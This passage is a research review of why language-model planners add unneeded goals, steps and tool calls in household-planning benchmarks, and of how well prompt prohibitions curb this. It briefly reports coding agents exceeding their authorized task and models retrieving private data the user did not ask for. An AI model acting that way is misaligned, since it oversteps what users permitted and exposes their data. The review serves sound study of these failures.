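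The CVPR 2026 challenge could have supplied newer baselines, but its winners were not due until June 2026. The leaderboard on Li and colleagues' challenge page was still empty in April, and the separate Embodied Agent Interface Challenge site had no results in May.

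## Why do models add what the task does not require?

The cause of over-prescription is unsettled. The evidence best fits two explanations, that models tend to turn the steps mentioned in an instruction into goals and that they tend to include an item when they are unsure whether the task needs it. Other explanations, such as reasoning that ends up in the answer, fit the scores less well. Several of the most informative experiments were not about household goals, so they are only indirect evidence.

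### Reasoning that ends up in the answer

Li and colleagues suggest that models include their reasoning steps in the goal list. A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece can build on the earlier ones, so models often do better on hard problems when they first write out the intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). The benchmark's prompt for goal interpretation includes an instruction to return only the goals. If the model still works through the "Drink" task step by step, the goal list is the only place it can write steps such as opening the freezer.

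If this is right, a model that reasons before it answers should add fewer goals. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini have a separate reasoning phase, and GPT-4o does not. On VirtualHome, o1-preview had higher precision than GPT-4o (31.8% compared with 26.4%), but o1-mini had lower precision (22.4%).

o1-preview listed 2.1 state goals for each one in the reference, the same as GPT-4o, although the explanation implies that it should list fewer stray state goals such as open(freezer). It did list fewer action goals (3.1 per reference goal, compared with 4.2 for GPT-4o), but o1-mini, which also has a reasoning phase, listed 4.2. The three models differ in more than their reasoning phase, so something else may explain why o1-preview listed fewer action goals.

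The stronger models added far more goals on VirtualHome than on BEHAVIOR, which is also a problem for this explanation. BEHAVIOR plans are longer, so models should have more working that could end up in the answer.

Results from later models support the idea slightly more. *HEAL* reports goal precision on VirtualHome for answers that contained no invented objects or states. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons before answering unless the user turns this off, reached 32.9%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 23.5%. That works out to about 1.8 and 2.1 goals per reference goal, respectively. The gain is small, and the two models are from different generations.

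*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, though on models that answer requests by calling software tools, not on household plans. For "check my balance", one call to look up the checking account is enough, but a model may also retrieve past transactions and card details. The researchers gave four models requests that left some room for interpretation and asked them to justify each planned call before making it. The average ratio of calls made to calls needed rose slightly, from 2.28 to 2.42. It fell to 1.68 when the models also had to remove any call they couldn't justify. Justifying calls is not quite the same as reasoning freely, but the result suggests that giving models more room to write does not by itself stop additions.

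Li and colleagues offer nearly the opposite conjecture for action sequencing. They suggest that some models may "overthink" short VirtualHome tasks and act on irrelevant objects, which could explain why Mistral Large succeeded on 78.4% of these tasks and o1-preview on only 65.2%. The error rates suggest a more mundane reason. The checker could not parse 6.6% of o1-preview's plans and found names outside the vocabulary in 11.5%, compared with 0% and 2.0% for Mistral Large. o1-preview also had fewer additional steps, although the check for these misses most detours.

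### Translating the instruction word by word

Li and colleagues also observe that models tend to translate an instruction word by word into symbols instead of relating it to the scene. This is a plausible source of extra goals in VirtualHome, because some of its instructions describe a procedure rather than a result. In one, the speaker finds the TV remote, grabs it, sits on the sofa, switches on the TV and changes the channel. A model that turned every verb into a goal would list five actions, which would help explain the large surplus of action goals.

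BEHAVIOR's instructions are closer to the formal goals. They typically specify where objects should end up, such as a modem under a table, so a word-by-word translation is roughly correct. This could explain why the same model over-prescribes on the other simulator but hardly at all on BEHAVIOR. It would also make some of the extra goals more forgivable, since the user did mention grabbing the remote. But it can't explain a goal that appears nowhere in the instruction.

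Models also tend to plan for VirtualHome goals that already hold, which suggests that they neglect the scene. A model would do this if it copied every condition from the goal into its plan without checking the scene first. Li and colleagues suggest that unneeded steps in action sequencing may also arise because a model loses track of having already opened a cabinet, or because it tells the agent to stand up without considering that agents usually start out standing. Losing track of an earlier step is a memory failure and has little to do with translation.

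*HEAL* tests more directly what happens when the instruction and the scene disagree. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, changed either the instruction or the scene description in the benchmark's goal interpretation prompts. They made 2,574 altered prompts, 1,596 for VirtualHome and 978 for BEHAVIOR, and tested 12 models. The table shows the percentage of objects in four models' VirtualHome answers that were not in the scene.

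| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Instruction also mentions an irrelevant object that is absent | 12.8% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Scene lacks an object that the task needs | 22.8% | 7.6% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Scene uses synonyms for the objects' names | 8.0% | 22.6% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Scene comes from an unrelated task | 37.6% | 36.8% | 14.4% | 36.0% |

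In some of these results, models seem to translate the instruction word by word. When the instruction said "bucket" and the scene said "pail", models often kept "bucket", and one answer used both names. When the scene had nothing to do with the task, more than a third of the objects in GPT-4o's answers were not in the scene.

But the stronger models did not simply copy the instruction, since they mostly ignored irrelevant objects it mentioned, such as a printer that the robot should avoid bumping into while shelving books. Models also substituted objects that the instruction never mentioned. In one case, the instruction was to turn on a washing machine, but the scene contained only a bathroom and a shower, and the model's goal was to turn on the shower. In another, a model that found no cat to pick up chose a pair of trousers.

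These substitutions suggest that models tend to produce some plan, whatever the scene contains. When the scene was unrelated to the task, the researchers counted an empty answer or a refusal as correct. Among answers with no invented objects or states, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave such a response 73.7% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3% and Mistral Large 17.3%. The rates were much lower when only one needed object was missing, between 2.7% and 20.0% across five models. The researchers wanted an empty answer there too, which is stricter than necessary because a robot without soap can still load the clothes.

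*HEAL* mainly measures invented objects, which the benchmark filters out before it counts extra goals. *HEAL*'s precision scores are more relevant to over-prescription, and they hardly changed when the instruction mentioned an irrelevant object. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 32.9% to 32.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 27.9% to 27.5%. Models therefore list many extra goals even when the instruction and the scene agree, so a mismatch between the two can't be the main cause.

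The study also compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its reasoning phase, which is a cleaner test of reasoning than comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o. Reasoning reduced invented objects when the task was still possible, from 12.7% to 5.7% with synonyms and from 2.1% to 0.6% with irrelevant objects. But it increased them from 14.4% to 22.4% when a needed object was missing and from 18.4% to 36.0% when the scene was unrelated.

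The written reasoning of two smaller models shows how this can happen. Both wrote that the washing machine was not on the list of objects but that the task implied it, and one concluded that it should probably include the machine. Reasoning can evidently lead a model to add whatever the task seems to need, and a similar process could produce extra goals from objects that do exist.

### An answer form with blanks to fill

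The answer format may also encourage additions. In goal interpretation, the prompt lists every action and object state that the simulator recognizes, and the model sorts its goals into states, relations and actions. The model may then pick items from these lists to fill every category, even one that should be empty.

Action goals fit this prediction. At least 176 of the 338 VirtualHome instructions need none, yet even Gemini 1.5 Pro, which listed relatively few goals overall, wrote about 1.6 action goals per instruction. But it wrote very few relation goals, so a model won't necessarily use a category just because it is available. Word-by-word translation explains the extra action goals equally well, because the instructions contain many verbs.

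An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same instructions with and without a category for actions. If the form causes the extra goals, removing the category should remove them. If translation causes them, some should reappear as states, so that "grab the remote" becomes a goal of holding the remote.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tools available while keeping the requests the same. The ratio of calls made to calls needed rose to 1.97 as the number of tools grew from 4 to 24, then levelled off at 2.00 with 36 tools. Most of the tools in the larger sets came from unrelated domains, such as travel tools added to a banking task, so models had little reason to call them.

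In a second test with two models, all the tools came from the same domain as the request. The ratio was much higher, at 3.60 with 10 tools and 4.21 with 15, and did not rise significantly with 20. A longer list of options seems to lead to more additions only if the new options look relevant. A household prompt could have the same effect, because most of the states it lists for a freezer or a glass have some connection with having a drink. Choosing a tool is different from filling in a form, though, so this is an analogy and not a test of the benchmark's format.

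### Learned associations and the useless key

Models may also learn to add steps from the text they train on. Recipes and manuals spell out preparatory steps, so a model that learns to predict such text will associate a cold drink with opening a freezer. It might then include the freezer in a plan because the two usually go together, without working out whether the goal requires it. This explanation predicts that models will tend to include objects that usually matter, even in tasks where they are useless.

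Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this kind of attraction with a key that opens nothing. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI that anyone can download. It saw a complete map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, moving one square at a time. The researchers used three kinds of grid:

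- **A key and a locked door:** The door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent needed the key. It collected the key and reached the goal in every run.
- **A key and no door:** The key had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.
- **Two equally short paths:** A useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

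The grid with no door is the closest case to over-prescription, because the agent sometimes made a detour for something the task did not require. But it ignored the key in 83% of runs, and only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal. Some wrong moves would head towards the key by chance, and no chance rate is given to compare with the 75% figure.

Collecting the key in the two-path grid reflects a preference more than a mistake, since it added no steps. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

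Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. Another possible explanation is that the agent was following advice from the prompt in a grid where it didn't apply. The prompt said that keys unlock doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing the rules about keys, or by replacing the key with an object that has no special role in games.

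The experiment also used a single model with its reasoning effort set to low. It shows that an object can pull an agent off course without being part of its task, but not that the agent adopted "get the key" as a goal, because a model that prefers squares with keys would make the same moves as one that has inferred a second goal.

### Including an item to be on the safe side

Developers usually train chatbots further on people's judgements of their answers. If people mind a missing step more than an unneeded one, this training could teach a model to include anything that might be required. Zhang and colleagues give a simple mathematical account of such a policy, which applies to goals as well as tool calls.

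Suppose a model estimates a probability *p* that the task needs an item. Leaving out a needed item has cost *m*, and adding an unneeded one has cost *a*. The expected cost of leaving the item out is *pm*, and the expected cost of including it is (1 − *p*)*a*. The model should include the item when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which is the same as

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

If leaving out a needed item is as bad as adding an unneeded one, the model should include anything more likely than not to be needed. If leaving it out is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20%, and the model should include many items that are probably unnecessary.

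If a model's probabilities are accurate, the precision of its list can't fall below the threshold, because every item on the list is at least that likely to be correct. On VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's action goals had a precision of 14.0%. With accurate probabilities, the model would have produced that list only if it weighted an omission at least six times as heavily as an addition. It may instead have overestimated how likely the annotators were to require each action, in which case the two weights could be closer to equal.

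Zhang and colleagues offer the formula as a way to interpret their results and do not claim that models perform this calculation. The formula predicts that vaguer requests lead to more additions, because more items seem possibly relevant. They tested this with 720 requests in eight domains, including banking, healthcare and smart homes. Each request came in a precise, a moderately specific and a vague version, and all three needed the same tools.

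Seven recent models from four families made almost no extra calls when requests were precise, but made 2.7 times as many calls as needed when requests were vague. For "Give me an update on my finances", one model looked up the checking balance and then the transactions, savings balance, cards and account details. The annotators counted only the checking balance as necessary, which is a very strict reading of that request.

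Vagueness may also contribute to the gap between VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. A VirtualHome label like "Drink" doesn't specify what should be true at the end, while a BEHAVIOR instruction to put a modem under a table does. Under the word-by-word explanation, the problem is instead instructions that spell out too many steps. VirtualHome has both kinds of wording, so each explanation may hold for some tasks.

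*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that models do more when a request leaves its limits unstated. The researchers gave coding agents, which edit files and run commands, harmless tasks with and without a statement of what they were authorized to do. Removing the statement raised the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Code went beyond its task from 0.0% to 17.1%. They conclude that an agent given an explicit statement matches its wording instead of working out the limits for itself. Household instructions rarely include such a statement.

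Extra tool calls are also more than random noise. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and found no significant difference in the number of calls. Different models also tended to add the same tools. On average, about three quarters of the tools that either model in a pair added were added by both. Each request came with only six tools, so some overlap was inevitable, but the agreement is consistent with a shared cause such as similar training.

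People may not want the additions. Zhang and colleagues asked human raters to imagine having made the request and to judge 340 extra calls. The raters did not want 71.2% of them, were neutral about 17.0% and wanted 11.8%. When the request was precise, they did not want 93.3% of the extra calls. If training on human judgements does encourage additions, it is probably not because people like each extra item. They may punish omissions more than additions, or prefer answers that look thorough as a whole.

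These ratings concern access to private data, which people may resent more than an unnecessary goal in a robot's plan. The study also compared finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced the behaviour. Researchers could find out by giving the same household instructions to one model before and after training on human judgements, and counting the extra goals each time.

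## Do language models obey instructions that say what not to do?

Forbidding something in a prompt usually makes a model do it less often, but seldom stops it entirely. How well a prohibition works depends on the model, the wording and how likely the model would be to give the forbidden answer without the prohibition.

One of the clearer successes comes from Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using five related words printed on a card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models on 194 Italian cards. When the prompt left out the forbidden words, 34.0% of the descriptions by Google's Gemma 3 4B still obeyed the rules. Listing the words raised this to 91.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it reasoned before answering and 72.2% when it did not.

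Taboo is an easy case because the model can check its draft against a short list of forbidden words, while a rule against intermediate states provides no such list.

### Misreading the negation

According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that older models such as GPT-3 often ignored negations such as "not". They also found that larger models did no better, or even worse, unless developers had trained them to follow instructions.

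Recent models still make this mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not" (Madrid, in this example).

Language models respond to negation to some extent. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models chose the right answer almost every time for positive prompts and much less often for negated ones. Adding negation consistently shifted the models' probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

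These failure rates don't carry over directly to a prompt that forbids extra goals. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and answering one is different from obeying an instruction.

### Naming the forbidden item

Telling a model not to use a word also puts that word in the prompt, which could make the model more likely to use it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer. Rana measured how likely the model was to give the expected word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and then forbade that word.

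The prohibition failed most often where the model was most inclined to use the word. When the original probability was below 20%, the forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers. When it was 80% or more, the word appeared in 44%. Rana summarizes the trend with a curve, where *P*₀ is the original probability:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀))

With the rule, use of the word rises from 5% at *P*₀ = 0 to 45% at *P*₀ = 1. So even in the hardest cases, the rule roughly halved the use of the word.

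Naming the word sometimes raised its probability. This happened in 27.2% of the failures, where the model's top answer still contained the word, and in 12.8% of the successes, or about 410 of the 2,500 prompts overall. In most failures, the rule lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models writing code followed more than 99% of the rules that matched their default behavior, and that compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against it.

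If plans work the same way, a rule against listing an open freezer would be least effective for the models that most strongly associate drinks with freezers. A general rule against intermediate states at least avoids naming the freezer. Rana recommends both this kind of wording and positive wording, but did not test either.

### One rule among many

A planning prompt contains long lists of objects, states and formatting rules, so a model might overlook a single prohibition. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, which read a file of project instructions before they start work. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took files that developers had written for real projects and added one rule at the end. The rule told the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. With the plainest wording, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5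 complied in 78.0% of sessions and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 6.7%.

The surrounding text may not be the cause, since the experiment did not test the rule on its own. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an earlier study by McMillan in which neither the length of the file nor the position of the rule changed compliance.

Even so, more rules mean more chances to break one. In another evaluation they cite, agents obeyed individual rules about 80–86% of the time. If the failures were independent, an agent given ten such rules would obey all of them in only 10–21% of sessions.

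### Rules that are too vague

To follow the instruction "Do not list intermediate states", the model must be able to tell which states are intermediate, and it got that judgement wrong in the first place. People can also disagree about which states are intermediate, as with the water in the glass.

Direct tests of vague prohibitions are scarce, but *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports a related test. The researchers gave two models a persona and checked whether it influenced choices it should not affect. An instruction that only prohibited this influence contained it in few of the 31 cases, while one that set out the persona's scope and a default contained it in most. The second instruction was both more specific and more positive, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

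### Prohibition or positive instruction

A prompt could say "list only conditions that must hold at the end" instead of "do not list intermediate states". The positive version gives the model a test to apply to each entry, and the open freezer fails it because the freezer doesn't have to be open at the end.

The two versions differ, though, because only the positive one rules out additions that are not intermediate states, such as an unrelated lamp. But taken literally, the positive version also rules out action goals such as touch(cat), which some tasks require.

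Studies of other tasks have compared pairs of instructions that are closer in meaning. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave up to 13 models the same requirement in different words, such as "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words". Tsuchida and colleagues compared an instruction to add the marker comment with a rule never to add or modify a function without it. The table shows how often models complied.

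| Study | Requirement | Models | Positive wording | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Exact number of words | 11 models | 49.5% | 39.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | A keyword exactly once | 6 models | 77.4% | 55.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Between 8 and 12 words | 6 models | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | JSON with the right fields and no other text | 6 models | 13.1% | 16.1% |
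| Tsuchida and colleagues | Marker comment | Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | Marker comment | Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 17.3% |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | Marker comment | gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 0.4% |

Positive wording did better in every row except the JSON test. The differences for the 8–12 word range and for Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance. The effect was large for Claude Sonnet 5, but the coding experiment used only one sentence per style, and "never … without" is a particularly awkward construction.

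Factors other than negation also affect compliance. When Zhan and colleagues used a positive sentence with the required word count at the end, compliance across nine models fell from 54.9% to 36.7%, almost as low as the 33.8% for a version that told models to avoid any other number of words. In their main test, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the positive wording.

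Unclear meaning doesn't explain the gaps either. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet this wording lowered compliance by 12.2 points.

In the keyword test, telling models to avoid using the keyword any number of times other than once raised the share of answers without it from 22.8% to 58.9%. The models seem to have treated a rule about how often to use a word as a ban on the word. A model could similarly apply a rule against intermediate states too broadly and drop required goals as well as extra ones, which would lower its recall.

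These results are a reason to try positive wording in planning prompts, but not a strong one, because the pairs all require something exact, such as a word count or a comment in the right place. A rule against extra goals only requires the model to leave things out.

### Obeying a rule in words and in the plan

A program can check a Taboo description by looking for forbidden words. Checking a plan is harder, because a model can restate a rule correctly and still write actions that break it. A model can also follow a rule's wording but not its intent. With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b never used a forbidden Taboo word, but it sometimes used a word with the same root. Similarly, a model told not to list open(freezer) as a state could list OPEN(freezer) as an action goal.

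In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) described 50 planning tasks in ordinary language, including rules such as not assigning work to a server that is already full. They checked every action against a hidden formal model and disregarded the language model's own explanations.

The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When agents acted step by step, the best result was 40%. An action that broke a rule ended the attempt, and most failed attempts ended this way, even though the agents could look up the rules at any time.

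### Adding constraints to classic planning problems

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested what happens when a planning problem gains one extra sentence. They used BlocksWorld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and CoinCollector, where an agent moves through rooms to find a coin. For each, they wrote 100 constraints of four kinds:

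- **Initial constraints** change the starting situation, for example by putting all the blocks on the table.
- **Goal constraints** change what must be true at the end.
- **Action constraints** limit what the agent may do or in what order, as in "Do not stack block1 on top of block2".
- **State constraints** limit the situations that the plan may pass through, for example by requiring that no stack is ever more than one block high.

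The models either wrote the plan directly or translated the problem into a formal language so that a conventional program could solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct plans in BlocksWorld for four of the models, with PDDL as the formal language.

| Model | Direct, no constraint | Direct, constraint | PDDL, no constraint | PDDL, constraint | PDDL, constraint added by editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
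| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 59% | 97% | 60% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 54% | 69% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking mode) | 92% | 48% | 65% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 28% | 16% | 16% | 14% |

The constraint cut the success rate of direct planning by roughly 40–55%. CoinCollector gave similar results, with Gemini 3 Flash falling from 93% to 57%. For the last column, the model first translated the problem without the constraint and then edited its translation. This helped Gemini considerably but made little difference to the other three models.

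Once the model has translated a prohibition correctly, the planner cannot break it. In the reference version of the stacking rule, the action "stack" has a new precondition that prevents the planner from putting block 1 on block 2.

The choice of formal language matters too. With constraints, Gemini reached 58% in PDDL3, an extension of PDDL that has its own syntax for them, but only 24% when it wrote code for a general-purpose logic solver. The researchers tried linear temporal logic only on CoinCollector. In that language, "never enter the backyard" becomes G(!backyard), which means that at every moment the agent is not in the backyard.

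These drops do not measure how often models disobey prohibitions, because the scores combine all four kinds of constraint, and many of the constraints require something rather than forbid it. The researchers leave negation to future work. Some constraints also make a problem harder to solve, so a plan can fail without violating the new constraint.

A plan can also satisfy a rule by accident. In the published example of the stacking rule, the goal is to have block 1 on block 6 and block 2 on block 5. A sensible plan would never put block 1 on block 2, even if the model ignored the rule.

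### Telling a model to assume nothing

In a later experiment, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, told models not to fill in missing facts. This prohibition is closer to one against over-prescription. Assuming a fact is different from adding a goal, but in both cases the model adds something that its input does not support.

In the main test, the agent knew which of nine rooms contained a coin but not how the rooms were connected. The researchers compared three prompts for direct planning:

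- **Assume nothing:** The model must use only the information given. The prompt includes the line "Do NOT assume any information" and tells the model to choose a subgoal if it can't yet solve the problem.
- **Infer:** The model should infer whatever is missing.
- **Either:** The model may choose a subgoal or infer what is missing.

The table shows the average number of failed attempts per problem, with the number of calls to the model in brackets.

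| Model | Infer | Either | Assume nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 3.10 (4.09) | 1.08 (4.07) | 0.03 (4.23) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.69 (3.68) | 2.16 (3.63) | 0.09 (4.43) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.61 (3.61) | 1.18 (3.96) | 0.00 (4.45) |

Every combination solved at least 99% of the problems, so the prompts mainly affected how many wrong guesses the agent made. The models also obeyed the prohibition in their plans. They almost never relied on a connection the agent had not observed when told to assume nothing, but did so in more than half of their plans when told to infer.

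The prohibition may not explain the whole effect, because the "infer" prompt instructed the model to guess. The "either" prompt also suggested a subgoal and still led to many more failures, so the subgoal can't explain the whole effect. But that prompt permitted guessing too. A cleaner comparison would remove only the line about assumptions.

The researchers also tested the prompts on simulated household tasks, such as finding a pair of slippers and putting them in a cabinet. Compared with the "infer" prompt, the "assume nothing" prompt reduced failed attempts from 2.83 to 1.33 for DeepSeek-Flash and from 2.67 to 0.14 for Qwen3.8-27B. It also increased the number of calls by 49% and 60%, respectively, because the agent had to stop and look around more often.

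The benefit was less consistent when models translated the problem into PDDL. In the coin test, the "assume nothing" prompt eliminated failures caused by assumed connections, but DeepSeek-Flash still failed 1.59 times per problem, nearly always because it had not updated the agent's location. In the household tasks, both models failed more often with this prompt than with the one that told them to guess.

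## What happened when planning prompts forbade extra states and actions?

Teams that told models to keep intermediate states out of the goal list scored far above an unaided model on VirtualHome and about level with it on BEHAVIOR. They also changed other things, such as the model and the number of attempts, so their scores do not show how much the prohibition contributed. In 2024, the benchmark's own prompts already contained some prohibitions and warnings, and models often did not follow them.

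### The wording of the original prompts

The original goal-interpretation prompt for BEHAVIOR instructs the model to turn an everyday instruction into symbolic goals. It describes the entries for single objects as the "desired final goal states", which is a positive instruction of the kind discussed in the previous section, and does not mention intermediate states. Its prohibitions are about form: the model must not add notes or explanations, and it must take every state and relation from a fixed list. The prompt includes one worked example.

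The answer form for BEHAVIOR has two lists, one for states and one for relations. VirtualHome's form has a third list, for actions, where models added the most extra goals. Part of the gap between the simulators may therefore come from the forms, since BEHAVIOR's has no place for action goals. But the forms can't explain the whole gap, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still have had about 1,030 false positives on VirtualHome without its roughly 980 extra action goals.

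The prompt for subgoal decomposition forbids redundant states, but the same list of rules also calls for output that is "as detailed as possible", which a model can easily interpret as a request for more states. All 18 models in the 2024 tests were given this ban, and up to 7.0% of their BEHAVIOR plans still had an additional step. Nobody ran the same models without the ban, so this figure doesn't show whether it worked well or had no effect.

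The ban was less effective when the models had to work out the goals themselves. Li and colleagues had 15 models plan from their own interpretation of each BEHAVIOR goal instead of the reference goals. On average, the share of subgoal plans with an additional step rose from 3.7% to 9.9%. Claude 3 Sonnet's share rose from 3% to 18%, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell, from 2% to 1%. A likely reason is that the models' goal lists included conditions that already held at the start, and the models then planned for them.

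The action-sequencing prompt for BEHAVIOR has no general ban on unneeded actions. It does explain that placing an object also releases it, so the robot needs no separate release action. Otherwise it encourages longer answers by telling the model to write several commands "rather than just one".

Its worked example even contains a step that the task does not require. The goal is a clean sink, a clean bathtub and a wet rag in a bucket. The example answer turns on the sink, soaks the rag and turns the sink off again. Neither the goal nor the action rules in the prompt require turning the sink off. Most people would want the water off, so this is over-prescription only in the literal sense that the benchmark's scoring uses. But a model that learns from the example will learn to add cleanup steps whether or not the goal mentions them.

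### The warning about closed containers

The action-sequencing prompt for BEHAVIOR gives models guidance about closed containers in several places. It instructs the model to make sure an object isn't inside something closed before acting on that object. The entry for putting an object inside a container says the container must not be closed. In the worked example, the robot opens a cabinet before taking out the rag, and a comment explains why.

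Even so, BEHAVIOR plans often lacked a necessary step. The rate was 6% for o1-preview, 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 36% for GPT-4o and 54% for Claude 3 Haiku. These figures include missing steps other than opening containers. Unopened containers were still a problem in 2025. Bao and colleagues use them as their example of an error that competitors tried to prevent with the extra rule "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting".

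A prompt writer has to keep this rule out of the goal-interpretation prompt, because a model that followed it there could add an open freezer to the goals of "Drink".

### A direct ban in a goal-interpretation prompt

The plainest ban on extra goals is the line "Don't predict states that are not explicitly required" in a VirtualHome prompt by Xu and colleagues. The prompt also restricts action goals to those core to the task. For example, "Wash clothes" should have the action goal WASH and "Watch TV" should have WATCH, but "Turn on light" should not have WALK, because a state goal already covers what the user wants.

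Before Xu and colleagues added their own technique, the two small models they tested listed several times as many action goals as they should have. If those runs used this prompt, a large surplus remained despite the ban. The surplus might have been larger without the ban, and a stronger model might have followed it better.

The word "explicitly" is itself a problem. The reference goal for "wash dishes with dishwasher" requires the dishwasher to be closed and the dish soap to be inside it, but the instruction mentions neither. A model that followed the ban literally would leave out both and lose recall, while a model that ignored the word "explicitly" would again have to guess what the task requires.

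The examples are more precise than the rule, but they make the rule's effect harder to measure. Turning on a light and watching television are both VirtualHome tasks, so a model can get these goals right by copying the examples. A higher score on these tasks would not show that the model had learned to recognize an unneeded action.

### Three entries in the 2025 competition

Three prize-winning teams in the 2025 competition put rules about goals into their prompts. *EAI Challenge in NeurIPS 2025* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Team SingaX, which came second without training a model, noticed that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the instructions were confusing, in some cases because they seemed to conflict. The subgoal prompt's demands for as much detail as possible and no redundant states could well cause such confusion, though the team does not name the conflicts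 it found.

SingaX rewrote the prompts with GPT-5's help. The team ran the original prompts and collected the evaluator's error logs. GPT-5 then read a whole log, summarized the main mistakes and edited the prompt file to prevent them. Most of the changes were rules, checklists and templates for common tasks. Team members checked the templates and added a few more rules by hand.

The team compared results before and after the rewrite with a large model. It reports ten improvements across all the tasks, ranging from 2.4 to 33.7 points. This comparison comes closer to isolating the prompt's effect than the final competition scores do. But the rules, checklists and templates all changed together. A template can keep a list short without forbidding anything, because it shows the model how many goals a typical answer has.

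In another experiment, SingaX generated 200 variants of the original prompts and used a statistical search to find the best one. It improved results by about 4–5%, even though the variants were not based on any error logs. A ban that raises a score by only a few points may therefore be no more effective than a lucky rewording.

According to Bao and colleagues, the third-placed team, CtrlAct, traced many errors in goal interpretation to ambiguous language and wrote rules for the difficult cases, such as whether "wash clothes" implies that the clothes end up clean. Such a rule targets one particular extra state instead of banning extras in general. Bao and colleagues write that the rules greatly reduced hallucination and misinterpretation, but they don't report error rates with and without the rules.

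The third entry, *Re2 Agent* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2025), won the award for the most innovative approach and came closest to a general ban. It defines goal interpretation as finding a minimal end state, and its prompt design removes intermediate states and contradictions. For devices, the design favors a state goal, such as a television being on, and allows an action goal only when necessary. It also prioritizes relations in placement tasks, which could prevent omissions like those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 2024 model that left out nearly all of VirtualHome's relation goals.

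In addition to its prompt, Re2 Agent uses a second language model call to correct the goals in the first answer using reference examples. The system also turns its failures into new rules. GPT-5 was the main planner, and each task allowed up to five retries.

The table shows the final F1 scores for goal interpretation, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the zero-shot baseline.

| System | Guidance about goals | Other changes | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
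|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None added | None | 37.8% | 85.4% |
| CtrlAct | Rules for ambiguous wording | Training and repeated sampling for other tasks | 48.2% | 83.2% |
| Re2 Agent | Minimal end state, no intermediate states | GPT-5, a correction stage and retries | 57.9% | 85.0% |
| SingaX | Rules, checklists and templates | Best of three answers, from Qwen, GPT and Gemini models | 64.5% | 86.2% |

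### What the competition scores can show

The three teams beat the baseline by 10.4 to 26.7 points on VirtualHome, while on BEHAVIOR they ranged from 2.2 points below it to 0.8 above. This pattern fits the explanation that the rules worked by removing extra goals, since models in 2024 added many on VirtualHome and few on BEHAVIOR. It also fits the explanation that the teams learned the VirtualHome annotators' habits, including which goals the annotators tend to add. For example, a template that reminds the model about dish soap would raise F1 by making the list of goals longer.

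The choice of model could also explain much of the difference. Demirhan and Zadrozny scored 22.1% on VirtualHome using GPT-4.1-mini with the official prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also without added rules, scored 15.7 points higher. That gap is larger than the one between Gemini and CtrlAct.

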